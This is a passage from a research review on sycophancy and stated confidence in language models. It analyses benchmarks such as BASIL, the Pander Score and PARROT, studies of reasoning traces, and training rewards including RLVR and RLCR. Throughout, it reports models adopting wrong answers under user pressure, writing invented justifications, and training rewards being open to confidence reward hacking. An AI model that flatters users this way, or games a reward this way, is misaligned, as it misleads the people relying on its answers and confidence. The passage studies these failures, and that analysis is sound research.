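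The prompts also differ in how they present the evidence. The prompt without an opinion presents it as known, whereas the other two present it as somebody's reason for a belief. This may explain why a third party's opinion slightly lowered the two Llama models' posteriors. It doesn't affect the comparison between the third-party and user prompts, which differ only in who holds the belief. When Atwell and colleagues changed "I believe" to "I am pretty sure" for Llama 3.2 3B, and made the same change for the third party, the extra shift rose from 0.62 to 0.86. A larger shift would be reasonable if confident users are right more often.

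Coherent probabilities can also be wrong. A model that starts 95% sure of something false and then follows Bayes' rule has no Bayesian error. On the questions with known outcomes, the models' directly stated priors had an average Brier score of 0.296, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time. BASIL can therefore show that an opinion made a model less consistent, but not that it made the model less accurate.

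BASIL's prompts also told models to provide only a number, with no explanation. The paper therefore doesn't show whether visible reasoning would have reduced the shifts in stated probability under user pressure or supplied arguments for them.

### The Pander Score

Models usually express confidence to users in ordinary prose, for example by saying that a plan "might not work out but there is still hope". In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how much such wording follows the user's view. They wrote 349 propositions on subjects such as nutrition, history and politics, and had two language models generate about 32 prompts for each, as if from users who doubted it, believed it or had no view. The same two models then judged the probability expressed in each prompt and reply by estimating what someone who wrote it would pay for a bet worth $1 if the proposition were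 true.

For each proposition, they fit a line

$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(v),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}$ means log-odds, $v$ is the user's apparent belief and $c$ is the belief expressed in the reply. The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope $\beta$. With a score of 20, a change in the user's apparent belief from 50% to 90% moves a reply from 50% to about 61%.

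In results from August 2026, the leading models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that assumed the proposition was true, with Claude Fable 5 rising to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. The researchers regard these increases as failures to question a doubtful premise, because they kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, such as a doctor's request for a report supporting a patient's discharge.

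In the Pander Score, as in BASIL, the ideal is that the user's opinion doesn't change the model's stated confidence. Botas and colleagues justify this by choosing propositions on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and by excluding prompts that contain new evidence. If users' opinions did carry information the model lacked, a positive score could be right. For example, if users who sound 90% sure are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent of the model's, the correct score is $100 \times 0.41/2.20$, or about 18.

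The screen for new evidence is hard to verify. In a check on 77 prompts, the judging models flagged one and human raters flagged five, with no overlap. The scores also depend on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from one of the two writing models than on prompts from the other, but the ranking changed little, so the differences between models are more trustworthy than any single score.

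A model can also average near zero while shifting in opposite directions on different topics. Claude Fable 5 scored 17 on moral claims and −8 on contested social science, where its replies moved slightly away from the user's view. Most of the models ran with a medium or high reasoning setting, but the judges read only the replies, so the score measures confidence expressed in the replies under user pressure and does not cover the reasoning traces.

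Botas and colleagues point out that a model with rigid beliefs could score well and still fail to respond to real evidence. A second set of prompts, in which users supply real evidence, would reveal such a model, because its replies wouldn't change there either.

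## What user pressure does to accuracy and stated confidence

When user pressure widens the overconfidence gap, it lowers accuracy, raises confidence, or does both. Researchers have measured the fall in accuracy in many models, but they have measured confidence less often, and mostly through token probabilities.

### Accuracy under right and wrong suggestions

In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) were the first to directly study how sycophancy affects a model's confidence. They gave four ordinary chat models 800 unfinished conversations and asked how each would end, for example whether two negotiators would reach a deal. Some prompts included a suggestion of the form "I think the answer is x, but I'm curious to hear your thoughts." Each question appeared once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, so they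 could calculate results for different mixtures of the two. They didn't examine reasoning traces. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no suggestion.

| Model | All suggestions wrong | 25% correct | 75% correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −45 | −28 | +11 | +31 |
| Mistral 7B | −39 | −19 | +23 | +42 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −38 | −22 | +13 | +29 |
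| Qwen2 72B | −21 | −10 | +8 | +18 |

A model that always adopted the suggestion would get every question wrong in the first column and every question right in the last, a difference of 100 points. The difference was 81 points for Mistral and 39 for Qwen2. These models followed both correct and incorrect suggestions, so the effect on accuracy depended mainly on how often the simulated users were right.

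A larger test used only wrong suggestions. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions with and without a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician confident in a wrong option. Each model gave a short explanation with its answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 18.4%, while GPT-5's hardly changed (92.2% without the claim and 92.5% with it).

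Çelebi and colleagues rank models by how often they chose the wrong answer claimed by an expert, but this figure includes questions where the model chose the same answer without the claim. That was true of 35 of the 47 questions on which GPT-5 chose the claimed answer, so only 12 of its answers changed to match the expert. GPT-4 chose the claimed answer 1,045 times, and 920 of those were changes. In 222 of the 920, GPT-4 replaced one wrong answer with another, which did not lower its accuracy.

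One example from Çelebi and colleagues also shows why following an expert isn't always sycophancy. GPT-4 first answered that a ring, a structure in abstract algebra, need not have a multiplicative identity. When a supposed mathematics professor favored the opposite answer, GPT-4 wrote that it deferred to the professor's judgment and that advanced texts define rings with an identity. The researchers call this an invented justification. But many textbooks do define rings that way, so a professor's opinion would be some evidence about which definition the question intended.

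### Confidence in the adopted answer

Çelebi and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave each answer option when it answered. They report that models became less confident in the correct answer and more confident in the claimed one. The table compares the rise in confidence in the claimed answer with the share of questions on which a model switched to that answer, calculated from their counts.

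| Model | Accuracy without claim | Accuracy with claim | Switched to claimed answer | Rise in probability of claimed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 18.4% | 70.7% | 69 points |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 80.6% | 50.2% | 38.3% | 32 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 75.7% | 12.7% | 12 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.1% | 61.1% | 8.1% | 6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 76.0% | 3.8% | 2 points |

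The last two columns are close in every row. They would be identical if each model gave 100% probability to the answer it chose, and models almost do this after writing an explanation. The rise in probability is therefore mostly a result of the changed answers. It doesn't show that the models were surer of the claimed answers than they had been of their own.

It is more informative to compare GPT-4's confidence in answers it adopted with its confidence in answers it chose freely. Its average probability was 94.8% for the false claims it adopted and 86.9% for its correct answers. That 8-point difference may understate the rise in mean confidence, since GPT-4 was probably less sure of the questions it got wrong on its own. By default, Çelebi and colleagues rescale the probabilities so that mean confidence matches accuracy when no claim is presented. If GPT-4's mean confidence started at its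 72% accuracy, it could have risen by about 23 points. Either increase is well below the 54-point fall in accuracy, so the gap between GPT-4's confidence and accuracy would have grown mainly because it became less accurate. The main results include no token probabilities for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sicilia and colleagues did ask for stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, and also recorded token probabilities. They converted both into probabilities of being correct by Platt scaling, which fits a line between a raw confidence score $z$ and the log-odds of a correct answer:

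$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \alpha z + \beta.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a small set of answers the researchers have already marked. If a model always gives itself 9 out of 10 and is right half the time, Platt scaling turns the 9 into 50%. This removes average overconfidence before scoring, so the method can't show whether pressure raises the number the model states. It can still show whether stated confidence carries information about correctness under pressure.

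The Brier score of the converted confidence improved when users made suggestions. For stated confidence on the conversation questions, it fell by 0.076 when all the suggestions were wrong, 0.015 when a quarter were correct, 0.022 when three quarters were correct, and 0.123 when all were correct. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that confidence estimates are generally robust to suggestions and could warn users of errors caused by sycophancy.

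But a model could show this improvement with confidence that carries no information. Suppose that wrong suggestions lower a model's accuracy from 60% to 15%, and that its converted confidence is 37.5% for every answer in both conditions. Its Brier score without suggestions is

$$0.6 \times 0.625^2 + 0.4 \times 0.375^2 \approx 0.291,$$

and with suggestions it is

$$0.15 \times 0.625^2 + 0.85 \times 0.375^2 \approx 0.178.$$

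The score improves by about 0.11 because nearly all the answers are now wrong, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Suggestions that are all correct have the same effect because they make nearly all the answers right. Mixed suggestions leave accuracy nearer the middle, where the improvement is small. Sicilia and colleagues found the same pattern, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models could tell which suggestions were bad.

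Their correction method, SyRoUP, adds the user's behavior to the formula:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \alpha z + \beta + \gamma_u + \delta_u z.$$

Here $u$ is one of four cases: no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, one from a user who claims to be about 20% sure, and one from a user who claims to be about 80% sure. The term $\gamma_u$ raises or lowers confidence for each case, and $\delta_u$ changes the weight given to the model's own confidence. On 3,900 reasoning and knowledge questions with only correct suggestions, ordinary Platt scaling of token probabilities explained 2.0% of the variation in correctness, and SyRoUP explained 13.1%. With only wrong suggestions, they explained 6.5% and 7.3%.

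SyRoUP learns how reliable users' suggestions were in the data used to fit it. If developers fitted it to well-informed users and then applied it to badly informed ones, it would raise confidence in wrong answers. It also corrects the confidence number after the model has produced it, so the confidence stated in the model's reply stays the same.

Pressure can also lower confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice made Gemma lose too much confidence in its first answer, at least when that answer was hidden. If a model with 75% accuracy keeps its answers but its mean confidence falls from 90% to 70%, it goes from 15 points overconfident to 5 points underconfident. Criticism could therefore improve an overconfident model's calibration if the model keeps its answers.

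### Questions the model could not answer anyway

A model that changes its answer may be abandoning an answer it had worked out, or it may have had no good answer to begin with. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, though they didn't measure confidence. They asked eight recent models a question with reasoning switched off, then had a scripted user push a chosen answer three times.

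Some questions were logic puzzles. For these, Yang and colleagues measured how hard it was to check the answer the user pushed, using a constraint solver to find the smallest number of clues that would refute it. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, for example, one clue may contradict this directly, or the model may need to combine many clues to rule it out.

| Question | Conversations in which the model adopted the wrong answer |
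|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles, one clue needed | 6.4% |
| Puzzles, 4 to 16 clues needed | 29.7% |
| Puzzles, 12 or 16 clues needed | 48.0% |

The puzzles came in pairs with identical clues and different questions, so the increase doesn't come from longer or stranger prompts. Yang and colleagues judged whether a model could solve a puzzle by its first answers, before any pressure, in the other conversations about that puzzle. Among the harder puzzles, models adopted the answer the user pushed in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually solved and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually failed.

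Swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't change accuracy, so any growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy must come from a change in confidence. Suppose a model gets all of 100 puzzles wrong at 40% confidence. A user pushes a different wrong answer on each, and the model adopts 36 of them at 80% confidence while leaving the rest at 40%. Accuracy is still zero, but mean confidence has risen to 54%. If the model had instead kept its confidence at 40% on the adopted answers, pressure would have changed its answers without worsening its calibration. Both outcomes are consistent with the data.

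*Talked Out of the Truth* seems to avoid this difficulty by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly without pressure. The study tested five models that reason about images and didn't measure confidence. Sycophancy was most common on yes/no questions about pathology images. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 76.4% of traces on these questions were sycophantic when the prompt included the pressure from the start, and 95.7% when the pressure came after the model had answered.

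But the models did little better than chance on these questions. Claude answered 94 of the 150 correctly, where guessing would give about 75. If it could reliably answer some questions and guessed on the rest, then about 38 of its correct answers were reliable and 56 were lucky guesses. More than half of the correct answers it later abandoned could therefore have been lucky guesses, and a model that is guessing has good reason to give weight to someone else's answer.

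### Forms of pressure

*Talked Out of the Truth* compared five ways of pressing a wrong answer on five models. The table shows how often they adopted the wrong answer, averaged across the models, when the pressure came with the question and when it came after their first answer.

| Form of pressure | With the question | After the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement of the wrong answer | 57.9% | 51.7% |
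| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Social consensus | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Stated belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Expressed confidence | 24.0% | 23.8% |

The flat statement also had the largest effect on reasoning. When it was included with the question, the share of sycophantic traces ranged from 31.49% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 78.88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. In a smaller test with three more wordings of each form, the flat statement and claimed authority remained the two strongest forms, but the order of the weaker ones was less certain.

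A confident user persuades the models less than one who simply states an answer, possibly because the models treat a plain statement as information supplied with the problem and "I'm sure" as a sign of somebody's opinion. The study didn't test this explanation. Expressing confidence doesn't always weaken an opinion's effect, however. Atwell and colleagues found that "I am pretty sure" moved Llama 3.2 3B further than "I believe".

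Findings on authority also seem contradictory. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-3.5, answering without reasoning, gave up correct answers 32% of the time when a user thought another answer might be right and 77% of the time when a Stanford professor suggested it. Yang and colleagues found that appeals to authority and other fallacious arguments worked no better than repetition. Across all their questions, models adopted the pushed answer in 15.0% of conversations when the user just repeated it, 12.9% with a fallacious argument and 13.2% with an emotional appeal.

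The two experiments started from different levels of pressure. In the first, the user was tentative, so adding the professor made the suggestion much stronger. In the second, the user was already "pretty sure" and repeated the claim in every condition, so an appeal to authority could add less.

### Repeated turns and a control without a user's view

Models that give in usually do so after the first push. In Yang and colleagues' study, 84.0% of the conversations that ended with the model endorsing the pushed answer had reached that point after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. Further pushes added fairly little within four turns, though longer conversations could differ.

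Letting the model answer before the user objected had opposite effects on Grok 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Grok adopted the wrong answer 36.9% of the time when the pressure came with the question, and 10.8% when it came after the model's own answer and trace. For Claude, the rate rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. Grok's result resembles the bias towards a visible first answer that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Claude's result shows that this bias doesn't always protect an answer from criticism.

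Confidence may also change over several turns when the user has expressed no view, and an experiment on repeated pressure needs to subtract that change. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested three models on 15 questions each and followed every question with four neutral requests, such as asking for more detail. Between the first turn and the fifth, stated confidence fell by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose by 0.7 in GPT-5.2 and rose by 0.1 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, on which its confidence fell by 9.4 points. No model's confidence changed on factual questions.

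These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the natural drift. The prompt asking for confidence appeared only once per question, at a random position, so it's unclear how Harshavardhan obtained a value for both the first turn and the last. The calibration results are even less credible. Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when the same question was asked again in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the first attempt. An error in scoring the answers is a more likely cause than a real improvement.

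### Reasoning as a protection

If models defer because they can't check a claim, they should defer less when reasoning lets them check it. Yang and colleagues reran two models at their maximum reasoning setting. On the harder puzzles, the share solved before any pressure rose from 69.9% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 24.4% to 98.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rate at which the models adopted the wrong answer fell to zero, from 19.2% for Claude and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

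Claude's improvement is partly due to missing data, because its replies on some of the largest puzzles ran past the length limit. In the conversations that Claude completed in both settings, adoption fell by 7.8 points. Reasoning also had less effect where there was nothing to check. When users pushed for approval of a personal choice, reasoning reduced Claude's endorsements from 44.2% to 25.2% but hardly changed GPT-5.6 Luna's, which went from 91.0% to 89.6%.

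Two versions of xAI's Grok 4 Fast show a similar difference in the experiment with false expert claims. The version without reasoning switched to the claimed answer on 23.7% of questions, and the reasoning version on 4.6%. The reasoning version was more accurate without the claim (91.1% against 73.5%), which may explain part of the difference.

Feng and colleagues tested six older models with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for a direct answer. They did not ask the models to state their confidence. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one the user suggested.

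| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sycophancy rate doubled with reasoning. Claude's rate also rose when a professor made the suggestion and when its original answer was wrong. The comparison for o3-mini is of a different kind because it reasons internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

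Reasoning alone doesn't prevent sycophancy, since every model in *Talked Out of the Truth* wrote a trace and still adopted many wrong answers. Trace length correlated only weakly with adoption, and the direction of the correlation varied between models. A model can check a puzzle answer against the clues, but a longer trace may not help it read a clock face or a pathology image. If it doesn't, the extra text gives the model more opportunity to reinterpret what it saw.

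### What the traces look like when models give in

When reasoning fails to prevent sycophancy, it can make the resulting answer look better supported. Feng and colleagues took reasoning traces that ended in the suggested answer from three open models and had GPT-4o classify them. On questions with a correct answer, the most common pattern was inconsistency, where the trace supported another answer, or none, then suddenly switched to the suggested one. Invented facts and calculation errors that favored the suggestion were less common. On questions of opinion, the traces mostly gave the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks.

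Such traces may be hard to recognize by their style. Feng and colleagues compared traces written with and without a suggestion in the prompt and found little difference in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or emotional tone. Measures of coherence differed, but not consistently. For example, repetition increased in Llama 3.1 but decreased in Qwen2.5.

This comparison could miss real signs of sycophancy because the traces written with a suggestion included many in which the model resisted it, and mixing these with traces in which it gave in dilutes any difference. The researchers also didn't measure how decisive the wording was, so the test doesn't show whether traces sound more certain when the model argues for the user's answer.

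*Talked Out of the Truth* separated the traces in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't, and searched both for phrases of doubt, reconsideration and deference, such as "I may have been wrong". Each model had its own pattern. Some presented the change as a second look at the image, others presented it as a reconsideration of their reasoning, and one gave in with almost none of the listed phrases. When the pressure came with the question, the phrases were nearly as common in traces where the model resisted as in those where it gave in. A detector built on such phrases would therefore need to be fitted to each model and would still miss some cases.

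Feng and colleagues also looked for the point where the open models turned towards the suggestion. They used a tuned lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into scores for possible next words, to compare the scores of the original and suggested answers after each tenth of the trace. Over the course of the trace, the scores shifted towards the original answer when reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, and towards the suggested one when reasoning introduced sycophancy. They infer that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt.

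The way the traces were grouped accounts for part of this result. A trace counted as corrected if the model gave the suggested answer when it responded directly and its original answer after reasoning. Such a trace is likely to start near the suggested answer and must end at the original one. The gradual movement between the two is more informative, because the model could have switched abruptly. The corrected traces also rarely mentioned the suggestion, so a reader would usually find no sign that the model had leaned towards it.

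*Talked Out of the Truth* tests whether a model's reasoning trace affects its answer. The researchers took questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure, and replaced its trace with the correct one it had written without pressure. The user's claim stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a final answer. On mathematics problems with figures, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct, compared with only 31.4% on the pathology questions.

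The mathematics result should not be very surprising, because a model that reads a complete argument for an answer will usually give that answer. The result shows that these models tend to follow their traces, but not how the user's claim changed the traces. The pathology result is more surprising because, in about two thirds of those cases, the model gave the user's answer even though the trace it had read supported the correct one.

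### The missing measurement of stated confidence

None of these experiments compared a reasoning model's stated confidence on the same questions with and without a user's opinion. Sicilia and colleagues asked ordinary models for their confidence and rescaled the replies, while Harshavardhan asked recent models but had the user express no view. These experiments therefore don't measure how much pressure raises or lowers the confidence that a reasoning model states to a user.

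Mean confidence over all questions can stay the same even when user pressure changes a model's confidence on every question. Suppose a user pushes a wrong answer on 100 questions. The model keeps its own answer on 80 of them, and its confidence in those answers falls from 85% to 80%. On the other 20, it replaces an answer it held at 60% confidence with the user's answer at 80%. Mean confidence is 80% before and after the pressure, although it fell where the model kept its answer and rose where it switched. To detect these changes, an experimenter would have to report confidence separately for answers the model kept, correct answers it gave up, and wrong answers it exchanged for other wrong ones.

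## How training rewards shape stated confidence

Training rewards act before user pressure, which applies to the finished model, and they affect what the model tells every user. They could have contributed to the 90% confidence in the exchange about 91 by depending only on the answer and ignoring stated confidence, by favoring responses that sound sure, or by favoring agreement with the user. A reward that depends only on the answer isn't strictly reward pressure, because it favors only correct answers, but it leaves overconfidence uncorrected.

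The studies in this section measured how training changed confidence on ordinary questions, but none reports how confident the trained models were when a user favored an answer.

### Rewards that ignore confidence

Many reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p$ whether the model states 60% confidence or 100%. The reward therefore gives no incentive to report doubt or to overstate confidence, and it does not correct a model that starts out overconfident. Declining to answer scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward.

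In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured stated confidence before and after this training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets with other kinds of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
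| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| After RLVR, asked to analyze its uncertainty first | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |

On HotpotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose, which suggests that training inflated the model's confidence. The trained model seems to have stated almost 100% confidence for every answer. A model that always states 100% has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5, and the trained model's results match all three in both columns. Before training, its mean confidence on the other sets was at most 93%, since mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE.

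But RLVR may not have caused all of this increase. The model was never asked for a confidence number during training, and Damani and colleagues obtained one by appending a sentence to its finished response. When they asked it to analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other sets was 0.39, about the same as before training.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report a larger rise in confidence in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR on mathematics problems, with its thinking mode off, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They don't say which kind of confidence this was, but the accompanying overconfidence figures, 0.312 before training and 0.362 after, match the token-probability results in their main table. The rise was therefore probably in the probabilities the model gave to its own text, not in its stated confidence, for which they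 report different results.

| Average over five mathematics sets | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell. If the model was overconfident at every level, its mean stated confidence rose from about 90% to about 95% while accuracy rose by 11 points, so the overconfidence gap shrank. However, stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and after training it was barely better than chance.

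Even for token probabilities, the evidence that overconfidence grows is unclear. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence by positive calibration error, which uses the ECE formula but counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. It therefore can't exceed ECE on the same answers, yet they report 0.362 after training, against an ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged over the overconfident groups alone, and that average could rise even if fewer answers were overconfident.

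They also offer a proof that RLVR leads to overconfidence, based on the fact that a model can maximize its expected reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. But their appendix shows that spreading probability over several correct responses gives the same expected reward, so maximizing reward doesn't require this concentration. The proof also concerns the probability a model assigns to text, not the confidence it states.

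### Rewards that favor sounding sure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a second model trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reward models score confident responses higher. The researchers took pairs of responses from a standard test for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to them, with a random number from either a high range (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3).

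When two copies of the same response differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether people had preferred or rejected the response. Because the copies were otherwise identical, this preference can't be due to confident responses being better. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they had without the scores.

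Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after training on human preferences. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the later versions mostly used the top of the scale. In the researchers' own training runs, the standard method raised ECE and lowered AUROC, although accuracy generally improved.

The reward models' bias toward high confidence numbers can explain this only indirectly, because the training prompts in the standard runs didn't ask for a confidence number, which left few to reward. The reward model may also have scored confident wording higher, and the trained model may then have carried that confidence over to numbers, but the experiment didn't test this.

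They tried two remedies. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on responses people had chosen and low confidence on responses people had rejected. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training. If $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence number, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

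$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

High confidence raises the reward for a response that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. Both remedies reduced expected calibration error (ECE) and kept accuracy about the same or improved it. On grade-school mathematics, retraining the reward model lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with standard training.

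Neither remedy rewards calibration exactly. The adjusted reward is linear in $s$, so the best report is 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. The reward therefore gives a model with 70% confidence in its answer no incentive to state 70%. Both remedies also use preference as a stand-in for correctness, so a wrong answer that people like would still earn more when stated confidently.

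### Rewards that favor a conclusion

A reward can also favor a particular answer. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, with no planted answers in the prompts. Sahoo compared the trained model with the original and with a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions.

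| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

ECE rose by 0.006 compared with the original model (p = 0.38). If the training had no effect on calibration, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in more than a third of such experiments. Sahoo says the effect is not statistically significant, and the result does not establish the "calibration collapse" in the paper's title. It doesn't show that the training was harmless either, because each interval is about 0.05 wide and the experiment could have missed a real increase several times larger than the one it found.

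The design would also make a larger increase hard to interpret. Sahoo measured confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters before it wrote anything. The model could have learned to state 99% confidence in whatever a user suggests without these probabilities changing on questions where nobody suggests an answer. The main results don't include how often the trained model agreed with planted answers, so it isn't clear how sycophantic it became. Before training, it had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

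The model was rewarded both for agreeing with the user and for using words of high certainty, so if its calibration had clearly worsened, either reward could have been the cause. An experimenter could separate their effects by training four versions of the model: one with both rewards, two with one reward each, and one with neither. Each version should then answer the same questions with and without a user's opinion, and state its confidence both times.

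Sahoo also adjusted the probabilities after training, using 200 questions to fit the correction and 800 to test it. ECE fell to 0.042 for the model trained to agree, 0.037 for the one trained on trivia and 0.060 for the original. The model trained to agree ended up better calibrated than the original, which would not be expected if the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 were a sign of lasting damage from the reward, as Sahoo takes it to be.

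Reward training can also lead models to write reasoning traces that justify the rewarded behavior, so training can favor a conclusion without changing the numbers in this way.

A prompt can apply similar pressure without any training by telling the model how its answer will be graded. The penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* were a grading rule of this kind. They hardly changed stated confidence, but they didn't favor any particular answer. A test for motivated conclusions would need a prompt that states which answer the grader prefers, and a control prompt that describes the grader without giving a preference. The preference must also carry no information about the truth, because if the model could reasonably take the grader for an expert, some increase in confidence in the preferred answer would be justified.

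### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected Brier score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

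$$E[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

Expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, and that maximum is $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, a model that reports its confidence honestly also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose a model has one answer with a 70% chance of being correct and another with a 30% chance. The first earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it states 100%. The second earns at most 0.09 on average.

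This reward reduced accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA, where RLCR got 62.1% of the answers right and RLVR got 63.0%, while ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On the other question sets, RLCR had higher accuracy than RLVR (56.2% against 53.9%) and lower ECE (0.21 against 0.46). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and to 0.68 on the other sets, which shows that the model stated lower confidence on answers that were more likely to be wrong, rather than lowering it equally on all answers.

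The RLCR prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and the rest from the analysis.

RLCR reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar questions but did not remove it. An ECE of 0.21 is still large. When Damani and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

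*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once. A model might give a patient's possible diagnoses as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, and its Brier penalty is the average over the three. On questions with a single correct answer, the format requires the numbers to total no more than 100%. In a study of pressure, researchers could use this output to see which alternatives lost probability when the favored answer gained it. But on medical questions, the model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, against 55% for a model trained to give one answer.

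### When a deliberately wrong answer earns more

The reward needs the correctness term because the Brier penalty alone can favor wrong answers. Under that penalty, an honest confidence report for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.21 when $p$ is 70%. A model that deliberately answers every question wrong and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.

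Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards exclude it. They let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Assuming that both functions are smooth, a reward never favors a dishonest report or a less likely answer if and only if

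$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c} = -\frac{g'(c)}{c} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

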